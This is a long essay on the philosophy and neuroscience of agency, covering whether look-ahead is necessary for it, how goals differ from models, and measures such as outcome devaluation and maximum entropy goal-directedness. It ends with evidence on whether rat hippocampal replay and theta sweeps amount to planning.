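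The implications of the necessity claim depend heavily on how strictly look-ahead is defined. Under a loose definition, almost every animal with a nervous system has it, so it can't separate agents from creatures that merely learn associations. Under a definition as strict as Godfrey-Smith's, the claim implies that most animals are not agents, including Tomasello's lizards and possibly his squirrels. A definition in between may be better, but if Dennett's intermediate creatures exist, any exact cutoff will be partly arbitrary.

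### Agency in simpler organisms

Some philosophers find agency in organisms that have no foresight. Tyler Burge, in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), attributes a primitive form of agency even to organisms without perception. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating its cilia. Burge counts this as action because it is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that serves a function in its life.

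*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions according to a norm. In the simplest organisms, the norm comes from the need to stay alive. A thermostat fails the third condition because its designer or user supplies the norm, and its survival doesn't depend on the room's temperature. *Mind Everywhere* is more permissive. It defines an agent as any system that can promote its goals, which could include a cell or a social group.

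An opponent can reply that these accounts describe regulation, not agency. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. When the concentration of food rises, it tumbles less often, so it tends to move towards the food. Nothing in this process represents the food ahead or another way of reaching it. One could describe the bacterium fully as a device that adjusts how often it tumbles. Tomasello also suspects that organisms without a nervous system have no goals, though in the Mindscape interview he says he is only speculating.

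The distinction between regulation and agency doesn't have to depend on foresight, however. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, agree that being directed towards a goal is not enough for agency. They even regard a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it towards the bottom, but the rock has no control over itself. They compare two swimmers moving away from the shore, one carried out by a current and the other swimming away from noisy children. Only the second swimmer's movement is an exercise of agency, because the swimmer's own wants direct it. By the same standard, *E. coli* has at least some agency, because it controls its own flagellum, the filament that propels it.

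Defending the necessity claim therefore requires showing both that regulation falls short of agency and that only look-ahead can make up the difference. Internal control, learning from consequences and go/no-go decisions are all less demanding alternatives. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects to Tomasello's starting with reptiles, since many fish and even older kinds of animal behave in fairly sophisticated ways.

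The claim that look-ahead is necessary for all agency holds only for someone who already defines agency by foresight. It is more plausible that look-ahead is necessary for choosing well when habits, feelings and learned rules give no guidance. Godfrey-Smith discusses an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A trial-and-error learner can use this only after it happens to shake a branch itself, but an animal that understands that the shaking made the fruit fall could do so deliberately the first time.

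Taylor and colleagues (2014), whose experiment Godfrey-Smith describes, gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box that posed a similar problem. The crows could repeat actions that had earned a reward, but unlike two-year-old children, they did not find the new way to get food. The ability therefore seems difficult even for a clever bird. But it may not require look-ahead, because Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether an animal could understand causes well enough to act on them without trying the action out internally.

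### A tower that becomes a network

The largest-step claim is easiest to state if cognitive abilities form a tower, with each floor resting on the one below. Godfrey-Smith thinks only the lower part has this structure. He adds *Humean creatures*, which can learn by classical conditioning, between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures. He relies on a survey of invertebrate learning by Perry, Barron and Cheng (2013), in which the animals that can learn by trial and error can also learn by classical conditioning, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the survey reports classical conditioning in spiders and wasps, but not trial-and-error learning.

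The tower becomes a branching network above trial-and-error learning. *Carnapian creatures* learn abstract rules. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to a new pair, even when the smaller object looks more like the one they chose in training. *Pearlian creatures* understand causes well enough to see how to intervene, as in the example of the branch. *Tolmanian creatures* make internal maps, and *mimetic creatures* copy others. Popperian creatures build on one or more of these abilities.

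The abilities need not appear in any particular order. Godfrey-Smith thinks bees might map, abstract and imitate without a rich notion of cause, while octopuses might map and imitate but have little use for abstraction. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can imitate but perhaps do none of the rest. He is cautious about this because it is hard to prove that an animal lacks an ability. He also accepts that researchers might yet find one innovation behind several of the branches.

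If the network view is right, how much look-ahead adds depends on an animal's other abilities. An animal with a map could use look-ahead to compare routes, and one that understands causes could use it to compare interventions. An animal with neither would have little to simulate. A good plan therefore depends partly on the map or the causal knowledge, and there is no obvious way to separate that contribution from look-ahead's.

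Trial-and-error learning is also a strong candidate for the largest step, because it lets the results of an individual's own actions change what it does later. Learning from others is another, although simple copying may achieve little. In a model by Alan Rogers (1989), imitators spread among trial-and-error learners because they avoid the loss of fitness that comes with learning for themselves. As imitators become more common, they increasingly copy behaviour that no longer suits the environment. The population settles into a mixture whose average fitness is the same as before the imitators arrived.

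Language and culture seem to add much more than look-ahead does. Dennett credits language with taking humans "right off the scale of intelligence", and Tomasello guesses that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not turn out very different from a chimpanzee in the same position. Both are mainly discussing cognition rather than agency. Still, Tomasello's shared agents can pursue goals they set together, and it isn't clear why that should add less to agency than simulating two routes to a nut.

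The largest-step claim is more plausible for particular animals in particular environments. Suppose an animal has ten possible moves, only one of which works, and each wrong move has a one-in-ten chance of killing it. If it tries the moves in random order without repeating any, it is equally likely to make any number of mistakes from zero to nine before finding the right one. Its chance of surviving to find it is

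(1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>9</sup>) / 10 ≈ 0.65

An animal that could identify the right move in advance would always survive. If a wrong move is fatal only one time in a hundred, the trial-and-error learner's chance of survival rises to about 0.96, and look-ahead makes much less difference. Survival measures how useful look-ahead is, not how much agency it adds, but the two may vary in similar ways. For an animal with goals, a good model and a dangerous life, look-ahead could well be the largest single addition to its agency. An animal that usually survives its mistakes might gain more from a better memory or from neighbours worth copying.

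## What a goal adds to a model

Look-ahead is useful only to a creature that has something to gain or lose. A simulation can show that a flood is likely, but whether to prevent, ignore or cause it depends on the creature's goals.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers often use *direction of fit* to explain the difference between representing an outcome and wanting it. We correct a belief to match the world, but we satisfy a desire by changing the world. In Anscombe's example, an inventory is like a belief and a shopping list is like a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the same contrast to separate believing, suspecting and expecting from desiring, wishing and hoping.

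The philosopher Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a definition. On his account, a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives something that contradicts it, while a desire tends to persist and move the person to act. For example, someone who sees that a door is open stops believing it is shut, but if they want it shut, they keep wanting that and get up to close it.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give counterexamples to both halves of Smith's definition. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road still believes the road is dry. Smith could restrict his definition to perceptions that the driver trusts, but trusting a perception means believing what it shows, so the definition of belief would be circular. Desires can also end when the facts go against them. A fair-weather fan wants the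 49ers to win, but stops wanting it once they start losing.

These are serious objections to direction of fit as a definition of human belief and desire. They matter less for a machine whose workings we know, because we can see what changes after a mismatch. When the weather model AIFS makes a bad forecast in training, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its forecasts better match the weather. When a room is colder than the thermostat's setting, the thermostat turns on the heat to bring the room up to the setting. But its temperature reading changes to match the room, so even a thermostat contains a state with each direction of fit.

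### Sterelny and Spurrett on preferences

Sterelny explains belief-like states as a response to an outside world that is often confusing or deceptive. He argues that no such pressure shaped what animals want. The parts of an animal's body all benefit from its survival and reproduction, so none gains by deceiving the others, and natural selection should make internal signals of need clear and reliable. Most animals can therefore manage with *drives*, such as thirst, and a built-in ranking that settles conflicts between them.

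Sterelny reserves the term *preference* for a representation of a goal in the outside world that an animal can use in planning. He grants that preferences have advantages, since animals can learn them, rank them and use them to meet needs their ancestors never had. But he thinks that only hominids and perhaps a few other species have preferences, and that much human behaviour doesn't depend on them.

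Spurrett replies that the inside of a body can be confusing too. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugars. How salt receptors respond depends partly on how much sodium the body already contains. On the human nose, cold receptors outnumber warmth receptors by about eight to one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the brain must judge temperature from very uneven signals. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, adds that even the genes in one animal don't have exactly the same interests, and that the organisms living inside it may have hostile ones.

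An animal that knew its needs perfectly would still face a hard choice about how to meet them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink or eat, since almost all food contains some water. These options differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are, and being eaten once is much worse than often being a little hungry. A fixed ranking of drives handles such trade-offs badly. Spurrett thinks natural selection can favour a more flexible system that gives each available action a value on a common scale and updates these values as the animal's needs and surroundings change.

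Spurrett and Sterelny are partly talking about different things. Spurrett's preferences are rankings of actions, which require much less than Sterelny's represented goals, so Sterelny could accept them and still hold that represented goals are rare. Spurrett agrees that few animals reason from ends to means, but he divides this reasoning into two parts. Simulating what an action would lead to is a representational ability, while evaluating the result draws on the same sensitivity to reward that the animal uses in ordinary experience. If he is right, look-ahead lets an animal apply its existing preferences more widely but doesn't create them.

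### A model without a goal, and a goal without a model

Godfrey-Smith imagines an animal that cannot distinguish good outcomes from bad ones but can still learn which events follow which. Suppose it instinctively withdraws into its shell when something strikes it, and a shadow usually comes just before the strike. The animal could learn to withdraw when it sees the shadow. This would help it survive because natural selection had already matched withdrawal to the strike, even though the animal would never register that withdrawing had done it any good.

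Very simple wiring could do this. One neuron registers the strike and makes a second neuron fire, which triggers the withdrawal. A third neuron registers the shadow but has only a weak connection to the second. Each time shadow and strike occur together, that connection gets stronger, until the shadow alone triggers the withdrawal. Nothing in the circuit registers how the withdrawal turned out. Trial-and-error learning needs an extra mechanism that lets the consequences of an action affect later behaviour.

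The neuroscientist Björn Brembs doubts that classical and instrumental conditioning are so easy to separate. One could say that a rat trained to press a lever has learned that the experience of pressing predicts food, much as a bell might. Godfrey-Smith replies that the bell rings whatever the animal does, but the rat has to press the lever itself, and predicting that food will follow gives it no reason to press.

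The imagined animal has only learned associations, which are far less than a model it could use to simulate future events. Such a model would let it predict more events, further ahead, but wouldn't make any of them better or worse for it. The example shows that predicting and preferring are different capacities, but it doesn't show that any real animal predicts without preferring.

Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues for the opposite separation, using model-free reinforcement learning, a method from computer science. A program learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. It can start by acting at random, and after each action it compares the reward with what it expected and uses the difference to adjust the policy. For example, if it expected a reward of 2 from an action and received 5, it might raise its estimate to 2.3 and become slightly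 more likely to repeat the action. The program ends up ranking its actions without any model of how one situation leads to another.

Brains seem to do something similar. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) found that the activity of certain dopamine neurons did not change when an expected reward arrived, but rose sharply at an unexpected sign of a later reward. This is how a signal of the difference between actual and expected reward should behave. Spurrett warns against reading too much into the computer programs, because many of them receive a lot of information that they would otherwise have to work out. A program that learns chess is usually told the exact position of every piece, so it never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight.

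Spurrett concludes that preferences could have evolved before anything like belief. He thinks the reverse order is unlikely, because a model that made no difference to an animal's behaviour would not benefit it. This reasoning does not apply to engineered models. ECMWF has good reason to run AIFS even if AIFS has no preferences, because its forecasts help people act on their own.

### One river model, two decisions

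Suppose the operator of a reservoir has to decide whether to open a gate. Opening it lowers the water level, which makes a flood less likely but leaves less water for irrigation. The operator has a model of the river that gives the probabilities in the table below. The expected cost of each option is

(probability of flood × cost of flood) + (probability of crop loss × cost of crop loss)

Crop loss costs 10 throughout, and the last two columns differ only in the cost of a flood.

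| Gate | Flood risk | Crop-loss risk | Expected cost if a flood costs 100 | Expected cost if a flood costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 |
| Closed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

If a flood costs 100, the operator should open the gate. If it costs 20, perhaps because there is only an empty meadow downstream, the operator should keep the gate closed. The model is the same in both cases. Opening the gate is the better choice only when a flood is more than 3.125 times as costly as crop loss, and the operator can't find out whether it is by improving the model, because that depends on the operator's priorities. A saboteur who wanted a flood could use the same model and would close the gate, because that makes a flood five times as likely.

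The model matters just as much as the costs. Suppose a flood costs 100, but a better model lowers the estimated risk with the gate closed from 0.10 to 0.04. Closing the gate now has an expected cost of 4.5, which is lower than the expected cost of opening it. Rats may make a similar adjustment. In an experiment by Balleine, Espinet and González (2005), which Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweetened mixture of orange and lime and then an unsweetened drink with only lime. They later showed a stronger preference for orange than rats whose lime drink had been sweet, as if they had worked out that the sweetness came from the orange. What they had learned about the source of the sweetness can explain this preference without supposing that they had come to like sugar more.

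The choice of what to model determines which outcomes can be predicted, but it doesn't rank them. That choice does reflect what people care about, since someone decided to have the model predict floods and crop losses and not, say, the number of fish. One could argue that a model is never neutral for this reason, but a ranking of the predicted outcomes would still have to come from somewhere else.

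### Making an outcome less valuable

In the river example, we know the goal because we made it up. With a real system, we have to infer the goal from how the system behaves or how it works.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine distinguish habit-based agents from intentional agents, and Spurrett notes that Sterelny seems to accept the distinction. An intentional agent is sensitive both to what its actions cause and to how much the results are worth, even when nothing in view indicates their value. Psychologists test for this sensitivity in animals using *outcome devaluation*.

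Researchers first train a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or making it ill after it eats. Finally, they give the rat access to the lever again but deliver no food, so that it can't learn from experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat immediately presses less than rats that still value the food, it must be combining its knowledge of what the lever does with the food's new value.

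Rats typically pass this test after a moderate amount of training. After much more training, they often keep pressing for food they no longer want. An action can therefore begin as goal-directed and become a habit. A companion test changes the effect of the action instead of the value of the outcome. Researchers deliver food just as often when the rat doesn't press as when it does, and a rat that was pressing to get food slows down.

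A rat could pass the devaluation test without simulating anything, just by remembering which food the lever brings. A rat that fails may still have goals, since failing shows only that the food's current value isn't controlling this action. Researchers also have to know which outcome the animal is after and be able to change its value without interfering with the action itself. This is easy with a rat and a food pellet, but may not be with an unfamiliar machine.

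### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve would. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice, and it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

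(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

The same method can reveal what the mouse wants. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

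The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. The method also assumes that agents always choose the best option and can find out about every change. It can make mistakes when agents share a goal, such as treating a human and a robot assistant as a single agent.

### Measuring goal-directedness

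Fornasiere and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so they need more than a yes-or-no test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

The score is how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it acts completely at random. The calculation doesn't assume that the system is competent. It takes the most random behaviour that achieves each level of success at the goal, then uses the level that best predicts what the system actually does.

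Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards it. MacDermott and colleagues score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

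A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for the intended goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still moved optimally. More ways of moving led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the target.

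The measure gives the maximum score to any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, if the "goal" is to perform exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal very little. A low score may only mean that the researchers tested the wrong goal. They also need to run different policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be unmanageable for complicated systems.

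### A thermostat, a chess engine and a forecaster

The three methods give different verdicts on the same machines.

| System | Devaluation | Causal test | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails, unless changing the setting counts | Fails alone; passes together with its designers | High for room temperature |
| Chess engine that searches ahead | Passes | Passes if it receives the new rules | High for winning, in difficult positions |
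| Weather forecaster | No outcome to devalue | Fails alone; passes together with its training, with accuracy as the goal | Zero for the weather; high for accuracy |

If everyone leaves the house, a warm room is no longer worth anything, but the thermostat goes on heating it. Turning the setting down seems to be a kind of devaluation if the setting is the thermostat's goal, but the thermostat has no knowledge of what its switch does to combine with the new value. Kenton and colleagues discuss what would happen if the heater cooled the room instead. The thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Godfrey-Smith's reward-blind animal is similar, with natural selection in place of the designers.

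The thermostat scores higher under MEG because MEG measures only what a system does under existing conditions. If the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat always switches the right way, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

A chess engine that searches ahead would pass the devaluation test. If its programmers changed its scoring so that stalemate counted as a win, it would aim for stalemate from its next move, with no further training. It would adapt just as quickly to a change in how the pieces move if the programmers updated the rules it uses in its search. An engine that plays from a stored list of openings would carry on as before, like an overtrained rat. So would a neural network that picks moves without searching, until someone retrained it. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, and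 they count the training process as an agent but usually not the finished policy.

Here look-ahead does make a difference to agency, because it lets a finished system adapt to new consequences by itself, where one without it would depend on its makers. A system that keeps learning by trial and error would also adapt by itself, but only after some damaging mistakes.

MEG can be much higher for chess than for the mouse's choice. In a position with 30 legal moves, the maximum for a single move is ln 30, or about 3.4. It would be lower in an easy position where many moves win.

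For the forecaster, the answer depends on the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any goal that a system cannot affect. If a forecast has no effect on the weather, the forecaster scores zero for every goal about the weather, however good its model is. It can score above zero for the goal of forecasting accurately, because its output affects its accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a comparable predictor, the *critic* in some reinforcement-learning systems. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring and is scored on the squared error of its estimates. Their method classifies it as a decision-maker whose goal is accuracy. By the same reasoning, a forecaster and its training together count as an agent, because training that rewarded predictions of sunshine would have produced a different forecaster.

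Accuracy is a goal only in a thin sense when a forecaster can improve it only by changing its forecasts. A forecaster of bank runs can also improve it by influencing events, because a public forecast of a run can help to cause one.

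## Offline simulation in animals: planning or memory

The weather model AIFS simulates the future for its users' purposes, but an animal has its own goals and might simulate the future to choose what to do. Rats are a good test case because devaluation experiments show that they pursue goals, and neuroscientists can record brain activity that represents places away from the rat's current location. Some of this activity predicts where a rat will go next, while some has no visible connection with its next choice.

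### How researchers record a simulation

The recordings come from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that mammals need for normal memory. Many of its neurons are *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. After recording where each cell fires as a rat moves around, researchers can estimate a location from the cells that are firing at a given moment. While the rat is moving, the estimate stays close to the rat's true position.

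When the rat is sitting still or asleep, the location estimated from its place cells sometimes moves along a path. This happens during *replay*, when the cells fire in rapid sequence as if the rat were running. Replay usually accompanies *sharp-wave ripples*, short bursts of fast electrical oscillation. The name "replay" is misleading, because some sequences run backwards and others follow routes the animal has never taken.

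*Theta sweeps* occur mostly while the animal is moving and follow the theta rhythm, an oscillation of 6 to 12 cycles per second. Within each cycle, the estimated location typically starts at or just behind the rat and moves ahead of it. Replay of a possible future path is a clear case of offline simulation. A theta sweep is borderline, because the rat's senses help determine where the sweep starts but not the places it reaches.

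### Replay that matches the route ahead

The best-known evidence that rats use replay to plan comes from an experiment on four rats, reported in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013). Each rat first searched an arena two metres square, with 36 wells, for liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more at a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day and moved the next. For the first 19 rounds, each search ended at a different well, so every trip home was a new combination of start and destination.

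Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 neurons at once and found between 144 and 373 replays per session. Replays lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered paths of 40 centimetres to two metres. When a rat paused away from home, its replays ended at the home well more often than at any other well. The replays also matched the rat's next route better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 rounds. When the rat was about to go somewhere else, the home well appeared less in the replays, which still matched the route ahead.

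A more recent study, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, reports that hippocampal sequences in the three seconds before animals set off differ according to their destination. One would expect this if the animals were planning. But the results are correlations, and an animal that had already decided where to go might replay the route as a result.

### When simulating is worth the time

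Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an artificial neural network on 16-square mazes with a hidden reward to find out how replay could improve decisions (*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*). The network's goal was to reach the reward as often as possible in 20 simulated seconds, restarting from a random square each time it succeeded. At any point it could take a step, which took 400 milliseconds, or run a *rollout*, which took 120. In a rollout, it simulated up to eight steps and predicted whether they would reach the reward. Jensen and colleagues built in the ability to run rollouts, but the network had to learn when to use it.

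A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a step, so it is worth running if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 steps on average. After eight million practice episodes, the network chose a rollout about 30 per cent of the time, most often when it was far from the reward or had just landed somewhere new. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented rollouts or shuffled their timing. The network was planning in the full sense, because a rollout that reached the reward made it more likely to take the first step of that route, and a rollout that didn't made it less likely.

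Jensen and colleagues also had 94 people play the same game online. People tended to think longer in situations where the network tended to run rollouts, but the correlation was only 0.19 and fell to 0.07 when the researchers controlled for distance from the reward.

The comparison with rats used 37 recording sessions from an earlier experiment, in which the maze walls and the home well changed between sessions. The rats' replays passed through walls less often than expected by chance. When a rat knew where the next reward was, it was more likely to take the first step of a replayed route if the replay had reached home. When a rat replayed several routes in a row before setting off, the later ones were more likely to reach home.

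Jensen and colleagues could measure their network's preferences just before and just after a rollout. Nobody can yet do this with a rat, so it is unclear whether replay changes a rat's choice. A rat that already knew the way might have replayed good routes and then taken them, without the replay making any difference. The improvement across a series of replays looks like a plan getting better with thought, but it could also appear because rats stop replaying once they have hit on a good route.

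### Replay that does not match the next choice

In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, the home well was both the rat's destination and a place where it had often found chocolate. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues separated the two in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (2021). They trained four rats in a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a large reward at any time. Before each choice, the rat had to wait 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan. After it had collected 4 to 15 rewards from one arm, the reward moved to another without warning, and the rat had to search again.

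If the rats were using replay to plan in the simplest way, they should have replayed the arm they were about to enter. They did this only slightly more often than chance, and not all of them did it. They much more often replayed the arm that had held the reward before it last moved. While they were searching, that arm accounted for about 20 per cent of their replays of distant arms before a choice, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if they had replayed all eight arms equally. They also replayed arms they had not visited for a while more often than arms they had just left. Within a few trials the rats stopped preferring to visit the old arm, but they kept replaying it while the reward moved to at least one more arm.

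Even after finding the new arm, the rats sometimes entered the wrong one. If replay guided their choices, they would probably have replayed the right arm less before these mistakes. Gillespie and colleagues found no consistent difference. A statistical model given the number of replays of each relevant arm did little better than chance at telling correct trials from mistakes.

A rat could also replay an option in order to reject it. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes a rat that twice replayed a path up an arm where it would get a shock and then a path up the safe arm, as if comparing them. But this happened on forced-choice trials, when the rat could not pick its arm, and most replays in the experiment occurred between trials at the main reward site. If a rat may replay a path before either taking it or avoiding it, a replay on its own is poor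 evidence of planning. Researchers would have to show that replaying a path makes the rat more likely to take it or more likely to avoid it. In the eight-arm maze, replaying the old arm made the rats neither more nor less likely to visit it.

Gillespie and colleagues think that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed the home well because they had often found a reward there. In the eight-arm maze, the rats' replays consistently favoured the current goal only after about five rewards. A tendency not to replay the path just taken could also make replays look more like the path ahead. This is a good explanation of the bias towards the home well, but a less convincing one of why the replays also matched the routes of rats about to go elsewhere.

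### Theta sweeps and the direction of the goal

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that rats may plan at other times, during theta sweeps. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined these sweeps in a "honeycomb" maze of 61 hexagonal platforms. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rise, steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Because the rat often turns around while it waits and can rarely head straight for the goal, the researchers could distinguish the direction of the goal from the directions in which the rat was facing and moving.

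Yu and colleagues analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats. The sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal more than in the direction the rat was moving or facing. When the goal moved, the sweeps of the four rats that learned the change pointed more towards the new goal than the old one, unlike the replays in the eight-arm maze. The sweeps were also more closely aligned with the goal before correct choices than before mistakes, but the statistical evidence for this is modest, with only five rats.

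Yu and colleagues conclude that rats use theta sweeps to plan as they go, but they found no correlation between a sweep's direction and the rat's next movement. While it waits, the rat also doesn't know which platforms will rise, so it can't be comparing them. The sweeps seem more like a compass needle that points to the goal. A rat could use them to choose whichever of two platforms lies closer to that direction, without simulating what would happen on either.

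Yu and colleagues also built a computer model of the sweeps, in which a separate input supplies the direction of the goal. The sweeps point towards the goal when the model has this input, and alternate between the left and right of the direction of travel when it doesn't. If the brain works the same way, it simulates nearby places even without a goal, and having a goal only changes which places it simulates.

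### Replay from memory alone

Some replay that looks like planning may not require evaluating outcomes. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro, 2026) proposes a model in which the brain links each experience to a *context*, a slowly changing blend of what has just happened. Suppose a rat runs past A, B, C and D. The context at C still contains traces of A and B, so neighbouring places have similar contexts. When the rat rests, the memory of one place becomes active and brings back its context, which then activates the memory of another place, usually a neighbour. Repeating this produces a sequence.

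The model forms links faster for new or rewarding experiences, so these have more influence on replay. It also reduces the influence of very familiar places, which would otherwise dominate replay. It never calculates how good an outcome would be. Even so, with a single set of parameters it reproduces many features of real replay, including backward sequences, routes the animal has never taken, and a bias away from recent paths.

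Zhou and colleagues aimed to match the general patterns rather than the exact measurements, and they assumed the damping without modelling how the brain does it. Their success shows that one can't infer planning from these patterns alone. Rats might still use replay to choose, because another part of the brain could evaluate the sequences no matter how they arise.

### Practice for later choices

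A middle view is that replay improves later decisions without determining the next one. In *The hippocampus as a generative model* (2026), Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues suggest that replay trains the brain's model of the world, using both real and hypothetical experiences. In *Exploring replay* (2025), Antonov and Dayan develop a reinforcement learning version in which a resting agent simulates actions and updates its estimates of how good they are. When it later has to act, it can use those estimates without simulating anything.

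Antonov and Dayan build on a theory by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw about which experiences an animal should replay first. The priority of an update is

gain × need

where gain is how much the update would improve the animal's choice at a given place, and need reflects how much the animal expects to be there. Suppose that a better choice at junction A would bring four extra units of food, but the animal expects to pass A on only one trip in ten. The priority of A is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If a better choice at B would bring only one extra unit, but the animal expects to pass B on eight trips in ten, the priority of B is 0.8, so it should replay B first. Zhou and colleagues object that the brain would have to know how useful an update was before making it.

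Antonov and Dayan extend the theory to animals that are uncertain about their surroundings. In their example, one option is known to give a reward 51 per cent of the time, while the other has an expected rate of 50 per cent but a true rate that could be much higher or lower. Updating the estimate for the uncertain option can be more useful, because the agent can keep choosing that option if it proves better. A rat might have good reason, then, to replay a maze arm it hasn't visited for a long time. But Gillespie and colleagues doubt that replay updates values in a way that drives behaviour, because their rats' choices changed much faster than their replays did.

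Other evidence supports the idea that replay serves as training. Nalluru and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned associations alongside sensory cues, then encountered the cues again while resting, which seems to make the brain reactivate the associated memories. Afterwards, they were better at inferring the value of outcomes they had not learned about directly, but no better at using what they had learned directly. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* (Thompson, Rollik et al., 2026) reports replay of a learned skill in the mouse striatum, a brain region involved in habits. The content of the replay predicted how much the mice later improved.

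Replay may also alternate between planning and preserving memories. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past.

### Simulation without choice

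A recording of a simulated path does not show that an animal is planning, even if the animal clearly has goals. To plan, the animal must also evaluate the path and use the result to choose. If the rats in the eight-arm maze replayed old arms only to preserve their memories, those replays did not even count as look-ahead, because they had no effect on what the rats did next.

In a broad evolutionary sense, animals probably store and improve memories so that they can make better choices later. But this doesn't make offline simulation a form of planning, because eyesight and sleep serve choice in the same sense, and nobody regards them as planning.

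These findings undermine one argument that look-ahead is sufficient for agency, namely that simulation in nature always comes with selecting an action. They don't refute the sufficiency claim itself, because rats have goals anyway. They also somewhat weaken the claim that look-ahead is necessary, since the rats often chose well without replaying the arm they chose. A defender could answer that the rats looked ahead during theta sweeps or in another part of the brain. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus, so if they simulate those routes, they must do it elsewhere.

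### An experiment to separate the accounts

To settle the dispute, researchers would probably have to change what a rat simulates and see how its behaviour changes, rather than record more replays. Disrupting sharp-wave ripples impairs learning, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that failing to plan and failing to update a memory could both have this effect. The method also disrupts replays regardless of their content and misses those that occur without ripples, which Widloski and Foster (2025) found in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*.

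Researchers could better distinguish the planning and memory accounts by decoding each replay as it begins, while the rat is waiting to choose, and interrupting only those heading for the arm that currently holds the reward. On control trials, they would interrupt the same number of replays of other arms.

| Purpose of replay | Effect on the next choice | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
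| Planning | More mistakes | Little, once the interruptions stop |
| Preserving memories | None | Poorer memory of the arm, especially after a long absence |
| Training for later choices | Little or none | Slower improvement, including on routes the rat has not tried |

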